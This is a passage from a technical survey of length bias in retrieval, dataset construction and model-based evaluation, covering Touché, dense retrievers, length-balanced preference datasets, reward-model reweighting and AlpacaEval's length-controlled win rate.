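| BM25 | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.785 |
| CITADEL+ | 0.339 | 0.362 | 0.703 |
| SPLADEv2 | 0.272 | 0.326 | 0.679 |
| DRAGON+ | 0.249 | 0.340 | 0.718 |
| Contriever | 0.205 | 0.303 | 0.650 |
| TAS-B | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.682 |

TAS-B gained the most, 0.520, of which 0.144 came from the cleaning and 0.376 from the new judgments. Much of its apparent failure was therefore due to missing labels rather than short texts. The cleaning also helped BM25, mainly by dropping the titles.

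The repair halved BM25's lead over TAS-B, from 0.205 to 0.103. But its lead over the best neural model grew from 0.028 to 0.067, so short texts and missing judgments cannot explain all of BM25's advantage. The repair also reordered the systems. Their scores before and after it have a rank correlation of only 0.6, so the perfect match between length and score depended partly on flaws in the test. Thakur and colleagues don't report the length of the retrieved texts after the repair.

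BM25 ran with $b = 0.4$ and $k_1 = 0.9$, which give a milder length correction than the textbook settings. With these values, the short document in the worked example would still outscore the long one, but only by 1.43 to 1.35.

### Current models on the repaired test

MTEB, a large collection of tests for embedding models (models that turn texts into vectors), includes a third version of Touché that appears to be the repaired one. The retriever GTR-XXL scored 0.256 on the original test, and *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) reports that it scored 0.624 on the third version. The repair raised other models' scores by a similar amount.

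Qwen3-Embedding-4B scores highest on this version among the 17 models in *Reasoning Quality Matters*. Its score of 0.738 is above DRAGON+'s 0.718 but below BM25's 0.785. The other 16 models score between 0.139 and 0.652. In *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (2025), six embedding models built on the language models Mistral and Qwen score between 0.391 and 0.490.

Missing judgments may lower the scores of newer models, so the results don't establish that most of them are worse than DRAGON+. The annotators judged the top ten results of the six systems that Thakur and colleagues tested, but a newer model may return good arguments that nobody has judged, and each of them counts as a failure. *Reasoning Quality Matters* also gives no BM25 score of its own, so the comparison with 0.785 combines two separate evaluations. Judging the missing results would show whether BM25 still leads.

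### The length axiom LNC2

Thakur and colleagues also looked for a theoretical explanation. Fang, Tao and Zhai (2004), in *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics*, had proposed rules that any reasonable search formula should satisfy, and two of these concern length alone. LNC1 requires that adding a word that isn't in the query never raises a document's score. LNC2 guards against penalising length too much. If document $d_1$ consists of $k$ copies of $d_2$, it requires that

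$$f(d_1, q) \geq f(d_2, q)$$

where $f$ is the score. Repeating a document should never lower its score.

BM25 satisfies LNC2 as long as the weight for each word's rarity is positive. Making $k$ copies multiplies both the word count and the document's length by $k$, so the adjusted count becomes

$$\frac{k\,\mathrm{tf}}{1-b+b\,k\,L_d/L_{ave}} = \frac{\mathrm{tf}}{\frac{1-b}{k}+b\,L_d/L_{ave}}$$

which is never smaller than before. In the worked example, writing out the 100-word document twice would raise its adjusted count at $b = 0.75$ from 4 to 5.3. Pivoted normalisation satisfies LNC2 only if the slope is small enough.

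Thakur and colleagues took 250 query-document pairs from the systems' top results and repeated the documents up to four times. Under LNC2, repeating a document should not lower its score. BM25 complied in 99.6% of cases, CITADEL+ in 75.3% and SPLADEv2 in 60.6%. The dense retrievers complied in only 35.2% to 41.8%, so they usually scored a text lower when it was repeated. Thakur and colleagues attribute this to dense retrievers representing every document, however long, with a vector of the same size.

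A fixed size alone doesn't force a violation. Contriever averages the vectors of a text's tokens. If the second copy of a text produced the same token vectors as the first, the average and the score would stay the same, which satisfies LNC2. But each token's vector depends on its position and on the surrounding tokens, so the second copy produces different vectors and can change the average. BM25's formula guarantees that the extra matches cannot lower the score, but a dense retriever has no such guarantee.

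The practical effect of these violations is less clear. Real documents rarely consist of one text repeated, and Fang and colleagues deliberately left aside whether repetition makes a document worse. BM25 satisfies LNC1 in theory, but in a similar test on real pairs of Touché documents it agreed with the rule on only 37.8% of pairs, less often than any neural model. The likely reason is that the software used a looser version of the rule, because real pairs seldom meet its exact conditions.

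### Length bias in dense retrievers

A more direct test compares two texts that contain the same answer. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, wrote 250 factual queries, such as which series the episode "Lost Verizon" belongs to. For each query, one document contained only the sentence that gives the answer. The other began with that sentence and continued with more of the article, without any sentence that named the subject again or repeated the answer. The answer came first in both documents, so its position could not explain a difference.

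The retrievers consistently scored the single sentence higher. This preference isn't necessarily a fault, because the added text contained little that matched the query, and LNC1 requires that such text never raise the score. BM25 would usually rank the single sentence higher too. The preference does harm when a short text without the answer ranks above a longer one that contains it.

Fayyaz and colleagues also had eight retrieval models choose between two documents. One was a decoy that repeated the subject's name twice and added one sentence about the subject that didn't answer the query. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. The models chose the document with the answer in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases. The best was ReasonIR-8B, which is much larger than most of the others. But the decoy was shorter and named the subject earlier and more often,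 so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure was due to length. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) studies whether rewriting the query helps with the same set of biases, including the one towards short texts.

Fayyaz and colleagues think the bias arises because a retriever has to compress the whole text into one vector, and unrelated sentences dilute the part that answers the query. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) supports a version of this explanation. Earlier researchers had found that the vectors of long texts bunch together, which makes them hard to tell apart, and had attributed this to length itself. The paper finds that changes of meaning within a text predict severe bunching better than length does. A long text that stays on one subject should then suffer less than one that moves between several, much as the textbook's distinction between repetitive and many-topic documents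 suggests.

*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cut the same online comments to different lengths and measured how similar their vectors were. With BGE, a sentence-comparison model, average similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612 as the texts got longer. The paper attributes the rise to length alone, but a longer extract also has more room to change subject, so the result is compatible with *Pooling and Semantic Shift*.

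Long comments were more similar to each other because their vectors lay closer to the average of the whole collection. A retriever can still favour short texts, because it compares each text with a query instead of with other texts. Queries are usually short and specific, so a vector close to the average may not be close to the query.

Subtracting the average vector, a common remedy for this kind of bunching, did not remove the effect of length. With DeBERTa, the other model for which the paper reports this, similarity after the subtraction was 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150. Comparisons of groups of texts by vector similarity should therefore use texts of similar length.

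### Reading only the first 512 tokens

*Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking* (Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models that can read whole documents with baseline versions of the same models, which were given at most the first 512 tokens of each document. On three standard sets of tests, no long-document model beat its baseline by more than 5% on average. If long texts are hard to compress, reading the whole document should give a clear advantage.

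This is mostly because relevant text tends to appear early in a document. An earlier version of the study, *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding* (Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues, 2022), traced relevant passages back to the web pages of MS MARCO, a large search dataset often used to train retrievers. About 86% of the passages began in the first 477 tokens, which make up only a third of the average document (about 1,400 tokens). A model that reads only this part therefore misses little of the relevant text. The 2025 study found the same early bias in six collections from BEIR, which researchers usually think of as a benchmark of short documents.

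To separate position from length, Boytsov and colleagues built a test called MS MARCO FarRelevant. Its documents average about 1,100 tokens, but no relevant passage begins within the first 512. The baseline models did about as well on it as random ordering. This is evidence against the explanation that they kept up on the standard tests because the rest of a long document never matters.

Many of the long-document models also scored at the random level, including RankGPT, which prompts commercial chatbot models to order the texts. Boytsov and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to rely on relevant text appearing near the start. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) found a related bias in embedding models. Irrelevant text inserted into a document changed its vector most when placed at the beginning. A test for length bias that adds text to a document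 should therefore keep the relevant part in the same place, as Fayyaz and colleagues did with their single-sentence documents.

One simple method did well on FarRelevant without further training. It splits the document into chunks, scores each chunk separately and keeps the highest score, so the position of the relevant passage matters little. After fine-tuning on documents whose relevant passages come late, most of the other long-document models overtook it, some by 13% to 28%. These models could use the later parts of a document once their training data required it.

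## Balancing length when a dataset is built

Dataset designers can also change what a model learns about length by choosing, editing or weighting texts so that length no longer predicts the labels.

When length is balanced in the test set, a length baseline scores at chance, so a high score must come from something else. Balancing length in the training set keeps training from rewarding the model for using it. If designers balance only the test set, models may learn the shortcut in training and then fail on the test. Length still helps predict the right answers on the test if only the training set is balanced.

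### Limiting length at collection

The simplest way to control length is to set limits before anyone writes. Toledo and colleagues collected arguments for an IBM service that gathers opinions from the public, and their web form rejected any argument with fewer than 8 or more than 36 words. Debate-club members and visitors to IBM's events wrote 6,257 arguments on 11 subjects, such as flu vaccination.

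As a second control, the team asked crowd workers to compare two arguments on the same side of a question only if their lengths, in tokens, differed by at most 20%. The arguments' individual quality ratings also had to differ by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so that most pairs would have a clear winner. After removing unreliable judgements and close votes, the team had about 9,100 pairs. The table compares them with the older pairs from debate websites, for which length was such a good predictor.

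| | UKPConvArgStrict | IBM pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of choosing the longer argument | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy of fine-tuned BERT | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| AUROC of length | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| AUROC of fine-tuned BERT | 0.89 | 0.86 |

On the IBM pairs, length alone beats chance by only 5 percentage points, while BERT beats it by 30. On the older pairs, the margins are 26 and 33 points. BERT is only three points less accurate on the IBM pairs, so it can evidently compare arguments without much help from length. Toledo and colleagues trained a separate model on each dataset, however, so the one trained on the older pairs may still have relied on length.

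The length controls may not account for all of the improvement, because the IBM arguments are also much cleaner. About 95% of them contain no malformed text, such as stray web markup, compared with 62% of the older arguments.

*A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* describes a later IBM dataset that limits length but does not pair arguments. Crowd workers rated each of its 30,497 arguments separately. The arguments have 35 to 210 characters, so one can still be six times as long as another. The Pearson correlation between length and quality is 0.21 or 0.22, depending on how the paper combines the ratings. The best BERT model reaches 0.52 or 0.53, and a bag-of-words model 0.32 or 0.33. The paper concludes that length is not an indicator of quality, which goes too far, since length achieves about two fifths of BERT's correlation.

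The main objection to a strict length limit is that it excludes deeper reasoning. Thirty-six words are enough for a claim and a reason or two, but hardly for an answer to an objection. In the larger IBM dataset, an 11-word argument that payday loans have high interest rates and "trap people in debt" gets the maximum score of 1. A model could do well on such arguments and still fail to recognise a carefully developed case. Toledo and colleagues concede that the limit may prevent a system from learning to handle long arguments.

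The length limit was justified for their purpose. They wanted efficiently phrased arguments, and they asked annotators whether a friend could use each argument as it stood in a speech, where a rambling one would be a poor choice. But as a result, the dataset measures only the quality of short arguments. A limit may also remove some real differences in quality, such as whether the premises are sufficient, which was the aspect that length helped most to predict in Wachsmuth and Werner's study.

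### Pairing texts of similar length

Pairing allows long texts, provided that both texts in a pair are long. Texts of unusual length often have no suitable partner, and requiring a closer match in length leaves more texts unpaired.

The allowed difference in length between paired texts should be stated as a number. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative texts by language models. Trained annotators scored the texts from 0 to 3. A pair qualified only if its scores differed by at least 1, two of three annotators agreed on the winner, and it passed a check for confounds such as "significant length disparities". The paper describes the resulting pairs as matched for length.

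The dataset's own statistics suggest that lengths within pairs are only loosely matched. The lengths of the preferred English texts have a standard deviation of 1,801.9, and those of the rejected texts 593.4. These figures would be close if the two texts in each pair had nearly the same length. The standard deviation of a difference is never smaller than the difference between the standard deviations, so the length gaps within pairs have a standard deviation of at least 1,208, about twice that of the rejected texts' lengths.

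The paper interprets the wider spread in length as a sign of creativity, reasoning that mediocre texts follow a formula while good ones vary in length. Whatever the reason, length could still predict which text is preferred. Suppose that the rejected text always has 1,000 words, and the preferred one has 1,800 words in half the pairs and 200 in the other half. Choosing the longer text is right half the time, but choosing the text whose length is further from 1,000 words is always right. A length baseline for these pairs should therefore test for unusual length as well as greater length.

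Four reward models that output a score directly averaged 52.7% on the benchmark, and 14 language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. The best model, a reward model that writes out its reasoning first, got 81.8% on the English pairs. The paper attributes the low averages to the removal of cues such as grammatical errors and length differences, and contrasts them with accuracies of 95% on an earlier benchmark. But that benchmark emphasises safety and factual errors, so the task changed along with the cues. The average also hides a model that scored 62.6% on the English pairs, well above chance for 1,200 pairs. (Two other models have almost identical English scores in every genre, which looks like a copying error.)

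*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs and again describes them as length-matched. Anyone who reuses such a dataset can check this description by running a length baseline on their subset.

### Sampling equally within length bins

Balanced sampling works on texts that already exist. The designer sorts them into length bins and keeps the same number from each class in every bin. If a bin holds more fake news items than real ones, for example, the designer keeps all the real items and an equal number of fake ones, chosen at random.

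| Words | Real | Fake | Kept from each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 100–199 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200–299 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 300–399 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| 400 or more | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 300 |

Before sampling, a rule that labels every item of 200 words or more as fake is right 70% of the time. The AUROC of length is 0.785 if two items in the same bin count as a tie. After sampling, both classes have the same number of items in every bin, so any rule that uses only the bin is right half the time and has an AUROC of 0.5. Sampling discards 400 of the 1,000 items, including all those with fewer than 100 words or with 400 or more.

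Items in the same bin can still differ in length. In the worst case, every fake item would be longer than every real item in its bin, and exact word count would have an AUROC of 0.69 even in the balanced sample. Narrower bins reduce this problem but usually require discarding more items. The length baseline on the finished dataset should therefore use exact lengths, not bins.

In a dataset of pairs, the designer balances the difference in length between the preferred and the rejected text. Each pair in which the preferred text is longer needs a matching pair in which it is shorter by about the same amount. If the longer text wins in a share $p > 1/2$ of the pairs, at most a share $2(1-p)$ of the pairs can remain after balancing. On UKPConvArgStrict, where the longer argument wins 77.3% of the time, balancing would remove at least 54.6% of the pairs.

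*LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2025) applied this method to stories from a Reddit forum where users respond to writing prompts and vote on the results. The preferred story in each pair is the one with more votes, and it had to be the newer of the two because older stories have had longer to collect votes. It was also the longer story in 65.25% of the pairs. The researchers sorted the length differences into 100 buckets and removed pairs until the distribution was symmetric, which must have eliminated at least 30% of the pairs. This left 2,480 pairs for testing and 43,827 for training.

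The best reward models trained on LitBench match the voters' choices on 78% of the test pairs. The best model without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matches them on 73%, and two small open models on 58% and 60%. Choosing the longer story should now score about 50%, so a simple preference for longer stories explains little of these results. A preference for a particular length could still affect the scores despite the symmetric distribution, as the example with 200 and 1,800 words shows.

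Fein, Russo and colleagues also trained a small reward model on about a million pairs without balancing length. It reached only 70% on the balanced test and chose the longer story in most cases. This is good evidence that the model learned the length cue from the data, and a test set with the same imbalance would have given it a higher score for doing so. The 70% doesn't measure the harm from length alone, because the larger training set also lacked other quality filters, such as the minimum number of votes.

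Balancing length can introduce a new confound. For *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) built a test of judge models that includes 130 pairs of chatbot answers with human votes. In the votes they drew on, the longer answer had won about 70% of usable comparisons. While building the test, they found that a step meant to balance length had replaced the length confound with one of difficulty.

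Even when longer and shorter answers win equally often in a dataset, the pairs won by shorter answers can easily be harder to judge. This happens if most of those pairs were decided by close votes. A judge that ignores length would then do worse on the pairs won by shorter answers, and a researcher could mistake this for a bias towards long answers. Comparing the annotators' agreement in the two groups would reveal the problem, and sampling on the margin of votes as well as length would correct it.

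Bellibatlu and colleagues also warn that removing an exploitable signal can remove a genuine one. They therefore publish the scores of simple rules that ignore the content, and they require the best judge to reach a minimum score before a task counts as useful.

### Dropping texts outside the shared range

Instead of sampling, a designer can keep only the items whose lengths fall in the range that both classes share, which discards fewer items. Thakur and colleagues applied only a lower limit when they removed very short arguments from Touché. In the news example, the designer would remove items under 100 words and items of 400 words or more, losing 150 items instead of 400.

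Baillargeon and Lamontagne tested this on the Amazon and Yelp reviews in which they had linked length to label. They also tried rewriting reviews to change their length. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy, in percent, on the full test sets. The overlap ratio describes the training data before either remedy.

| Reviews | Overlap ratio | No remedy | Dropping | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80% | 87.7 | 95.4 | 90.4 |
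| Amazon | 50% | 70.3 | 95.2 | 77.2 |
| Amazon | 25% | 60.0 | 94.7 | 69.2 |
| Amazon | 0% | 53.2 | – | 62.8 |
| Yelp | 80% | 94.4 | 98.1 | 86.6 |
| Yelp | 50% | 74.6 | 97.8 | 73.9 |
| Yelp | 25% | 64.5 | 97.5 | 79.1 |
| Yelp | 0% | 56.0 | – | 69.0 |

Dropping the reviews outside the shared length range restored accuracy to about the level of a model trained on the original data (94.7% on Amazon and 97.6% on Yelp). At 25% overlap on Amazon, all the remaining reviews had roughly 70 to 85 tokens, yet the model still classified reviews of every length well. With no overlap, the method leaves no training data.

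These results are probably better than most designers can expect. The original Amazon training set has 3.6 million reviews, so even a narrow range of lengths contains plenty of examples, and a pretrained model needs relatively few to learn whether a review is positive. Limiting a dataset of a thousand texts in the same way would leave far fewer examples for training.

The confound was also unusually easy to remove, because it came from sharp cut-offs. Inside the shared range, both classes kept nearly their natural lengths, which barely predict the label. In most real datasets, one class becomes gradually more common as length increases, even inside the shared range, so length can be unbalanced when the overlap is 100%. In the news example, dropping the two outer bins lowers the AUROC of length only from 0.785 to 0.70.

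### Rewriting texts to change their length

Rewriting keeps every text and can create overlap in length between classes where none exists. Baillargeon and Lamontagne rewrote reviews with RoBERTa, a model that can fill in hidden words. They lengthened reviews from the short class by inserting blanks at random, on average 15 for every 100 tokens, and letting the model fill them. They shortened reviews from the long class by replacing two neighbouring words with one blank. They then added the rewritten reviews to the training data.

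On Amazon, this remedy helped at every level of overlap, but much less than dropping reviews did. It was the only remedy available when there was no overlap. On Yelp, it lowered accuracy slightly at 50% overlap and by almost eight points at 80%.

One reason for the smaller gains is that the method only partly closed the length gap. On Amazon, for example, it raised a 50% overlap to 65%. The losses on Yelp are harder to explain. The inserted words may have changed the opinion in some reviews, since a single "not" can do that. The edits may also have left a new cue, because only short-class reviews received insertions and only long-class reviews lost words. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small loss at 50% may be due to chance.

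Current language models can rewrite whole texts fluently, but the rewriting can still change a text's quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares having people evaluate AI-written work with a rubric and having them choose between two outputs. Each output had an intended level of quality, and the one meant to be better was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. To separate length from quality, the researchers had a model regenerate the weaker outputs until they were longer than the better ones, then asked the same annotators to judge the pairs again.

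Let $Q$ be the advantage that the better output owes to its quality and $L$ the advantage that it owes to being longer, both in percentage points. If making it the shorter one reverses the effect of length exactly, its win rates are

$$\text{original} = 50 + Q + L, \qquad \text{reversed} = 50 + Q - L$$

The paper finds $Q = 7.0$ and $L = 13.3$, which correspond to win rates of 70.3% and 43.7%. At equal length, the better output would win about 57% of the time, so about two thirds of its original advantage was associated with length.

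Not all of that two thirds was necessarily bias. A longer output can contain more useful analysis, and the regenerated outputs may have been better than the originals. Either would make $L$ larger even if the annotators cared only about content. As the paper acknowledges, its calculation cannot separate a preference for length from a preference for better work. A designer who wants to use rewritten texts in a benchmark needs human judgements of whether rewriting changed their quality, like those that Zhang and colleagues collected for translations.

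### Reweighting examples

Reweighting leaves the texts alone and changes how much each one counts in training. To balance two classes, the designer can give each text the weight

$$w = \frac{n_1 + n_2}{2\,n_c}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of texts from the two classes in its length bin and $n_c$ is the number from its own class. In the 300–399 bin of the news example, each of the 50 real items gets a weight of 2.5 and each of the 200 fake ones a weight of 0.625, so both classes have a total weight of 125. A length baseline that uses only the bins scores at chance on the weighted data.

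Weighting uses 850 of the 1,000 items, compared with 600 for balanced sampling. It still excludes the outer bins, because no weight can balance a class that is absent. The 850 items also provide less information than 850 equally weighted ones would, because a few of them have a large influence. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is a common measure of this loss and is about 703 here.

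Much larger weights can replace one length bias with the opposite one. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tested a length-only reweighting on a nine-billion-parameter reward model trained on 74,508 pairs of answers. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent on RM-Bench and on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. RM-Bench has short, detailed, and detailed and formatted versions of each right and wrong answer. In easy pairs the right answer is longer or more heavily formatted, in hard pairs the wrong answer is, and in normal pairs the styles match.

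| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Length-only weights | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |
| Patterning weights | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |

Length-only reweighting raised accuracy on hard pairs by 30 points and lowered it on easy pairs by 41. The model now did better when the right answer was short and plain, so it had apparently gone from favouring longer answers to penalising them. Its score on RewardBench 2 also fell by 9.4 points.

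The weights explain this result. If $z$ is the preferred answer's lead in words over the rejected one, in standard deviations from the average lead, the formula works out at

$$w = 0.966 - 2.47\,z$$

for pairs with $z$ between −1 and 1, while all other pairs keep a weight of 1. The weight is negative whenever $z$ is above about 0.39. The paper handles a negative weight by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. At $z = 1$, the model therefore learns that the shorter, rejected answer was the better one, and the pair counts 1.5 times. Balancing within bins would never do this, because all of its weights are positive.

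The experiment is a poor guide to what moderate reweighting by length can achieve. Wang, Donoway and Murfet note that they did not tune the strength of the weights and that a different setting might give a better trade-off. The result also comes from a single run. They designed the experiment to check whether a simple length rule could match their own method, patterning, which estimates how each training pair affects the model's errors on the easy, normal and hard pairs and weights the pair accordingly.

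Patterning did less damage, but it also mostly traded accuracy on easy pairs for accuracy on hard ones, gaining 14.2 points on hard pairs and losing 14.0 on easy ones over five runs. Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on current high-end processors. The method used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure the result.

Patterning's worst side effect was on cases where the longer answer is better. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and a helpful answer to these is naturally longer than a refusal. On easy pairs of this type, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal in favour of an answer at least twice as long. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27. Resetting their weights to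 1 and retraining raised accuracy to 83.0% without reducing the gain on hard pairs.

More and better data can improve accuracy on both easy and hard pairs. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite the Skywork series of reward models, whose developers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. A version built on Llama 3.1 8B scores 97.0% on easy pairs and 86.5% on hard ones, while its predecessor scored 70.5% and 49.3%. The selection did not target length specifically, and few dataset designers have 40 million pairs to choose from.

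### Features that balancing leaves behind

Length can be balanced over a whole dataset and still help a model that combines it with another feature. Suppose that positive book reviews are long and negative ones short, while positive film reviews are short and negative ones long. If the four groups are the same size, length alone does not predict the label. But a model that can tell book reviews from film reviews can get every label right from length, without understanding the opinion. Balancing length separately for books and films solves this.

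Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing has no natural end. In one of their examples, the training data labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four phrases, and then misread "not very good" because it contains "very good". The designer could then balance pairs of words, then triples, and so on. But once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, nothing in the texts predicts the labels, so the model has nothing to learn.

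They doubt that any point between these extremes removes every misleading cue and keeps enough useful information. In practice, the texts run out much sooner. With five length bins, ten topics and four sources, a dataset has 200 combinations to balance, so a thousand texts would average five per combination.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also question whether balancing is desirable. When a text leaves something unsaid, people rely on default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model that never learned them would understand language less well.

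Their argument is strongest against trying to remove every misleading cue, and they acknowledge that balancing can remove some cues and improve performance on new data. A designer who wants a benchmark on which length fails as a predictor has a more modest aim. Their point about default assumptions also has little force when lengths differ only because of how people collected the texts. For example, understanding English doesn't require knowing that neutral sentences in SNLI tend to be long. The point matters more for essays and arguments, where longer texts may really be better and balancing length could remove some of what the grades are meant to measure.

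As one alternative, Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest giving a pretrained model a few examples instead of fine-tuning it on a large dataset, so that it sees fewer accidental patterns. They expect the problem to be smaller still when the examples appear only in the prompt. This is doubtful for length, because Schoch and Ji produced a length bias with 16 examples in a prompt. Even a handful of examples should therefore have similar lengths across the classes.

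*When More is Less* (2023) tested balancing on models trained to recognise diseases using data from two hospitals. If a disease is more common at one hospital, a model can learn to recognise the hospital instead. Balancing the disease rates between the hospitals often, but not always, improved accuracy for the group of patients on which the model did worst. It helped more consistently when the balanced and unbalanced training sets were the same size, which suggests that some of the failures came from discarding data. Similarly, training one model on length-balanced text and another on a random sample of the original data of the same size separates the effect of balancing length from the effect of having fewer examples.

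## Correcting comparisons for length after scoring

Researchers can still correct for length when the texts are fixed and people or judge models have already compared them, which is too late to balance the dataset. They can keep only the pairs of nearly equal length, or fit a regression that includes length and use its prediction for equal lengths. Both methods can remove real differences in quality along with bias.

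### Comparing only pairs of similar length

Chacón Sartori and García (May 2026) used a length band to check their results in *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They study systems in which a language model answers a question from passages that another program has selected. They used 200 questions on computer science and 200 on materials science, all "multi-hop", meaning that a good answer combines evidence from several research papers.

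Their program, GADMEC, looks for a set of passages that covers the different aspects of a question. They compared it with a greedy method that takes the passages most similar to the question. Both methods passed up to 2,000 tokens of evidence to the same language model, which wrote an answer of at most 300 tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 then picked the better answer.

Leaving out ties, GADMEC won 57.4% of comparisons in computer science and 58.9% in materials science. Chacón Sartori and García had decided before the judging to repeat the analysis on pairs of answers within 200 characters of each other. In that band, the win rates were 50.0% and 56.1%. They later tried other widths:

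| Largest difference in characters | Computer science | Materials science |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.8% | 54.8% |
| 100 | 50.9% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| 200 (chosen in advance) | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| 300 | 53.7% | 55.5% |
| 400 | 53.3% | 56.3% |
| No limit | 57.4% | 58.9% |

The samples are too small to show that GADMEC's advantage was due to length in computer science but not in materials science. At 200 characters, the 95% intervals run from 39.8% to 60.4% in computer science and from 46.4% to 65.2% in materials science, so each field's result is compatible with the other's. Neither field's original advantage over the greedy method met the study's threshold for significance once the analysis allowed for the questions coming in ten groups per field.

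The table also shows why it matters to choose the band width in advance. In computer science, someone who picked the width after seeing the results could report anything from a clear loss to a modest win. The wider bands contain all the pairs in the narrower ones, so similar results across rows are not independent confirmations.

Answers within a band can still differ in length. In materials science, GADMEC's answer was longer in 63 of the pairs within 200 characters and shorter in 44. Chacón Sartori and García suggest that better evidence may itself lead to longer answers, because it gives the language model more to write about. This is plausible, since both methods had the same limits on evidence and answer length. If they are right, even the small fall in materials science may have removed some of GADMEC's real advantage.

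### The length-controlled win rate of AlpacaEval

A regression uses all the pairs, including those with very different lengths. The best-known example comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots on 805 instructions. For each instruction, the tested chatbot and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each write an answer. A judge model, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested chatbot's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

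AlpacaEval's designers did not originally correct for length because they had found that people, like the automated judge, preferred longer answers. After the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

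They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a tested model $m$, the baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, the predicted probability that $m$ wins is

$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences in length.

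The model term is the general difference in strength between the model and the baseline. In the length term, $\phi_m$ measures how closely the verdicts on this model follow length. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1 and −1, so making a very long answer even longer adds almost nothing to the term. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ describes how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ describes how much this difficulty affects the comparison.

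Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction with a joint regression on all the models. They then keep those values fixed and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change the other models' scores.

If the two answers have the same length, $\ell_m - \ell_b$ is 0 and so is the whole length term. The length-controlled win rate leaves this term out and averages over the instructions:

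$$\text{win rate}_{LC} = 100 \times \frac{1}{805}\sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

For example, suppose the model term is −0.5, $\phi_m$ is 1, and the instruction term is 0. If the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is $\tanh(1) = 0.76$. The predicted probability of winning is then $\sigma(0.26) = 0.57$. Without the length term it is $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.38$, so according to the regression, the chatbot leads only because its answer is longer.

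The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 30% into 70%. Most simpler corrections, such as dividing the score by length, lack these properties.

### Effects on verbosity and on agreement with people

To test whether the correction worked, Dubois and colleagues told several models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table gives win rates in percent.

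| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

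Asking GPT-4 Turbo for detail raised its win rate by 14 points before the length correction and by less than 2 after it. Over all the models, the standard deviation of the win rate across the three prompts, as a share of the average win rate, fell from about 25% to 10%.

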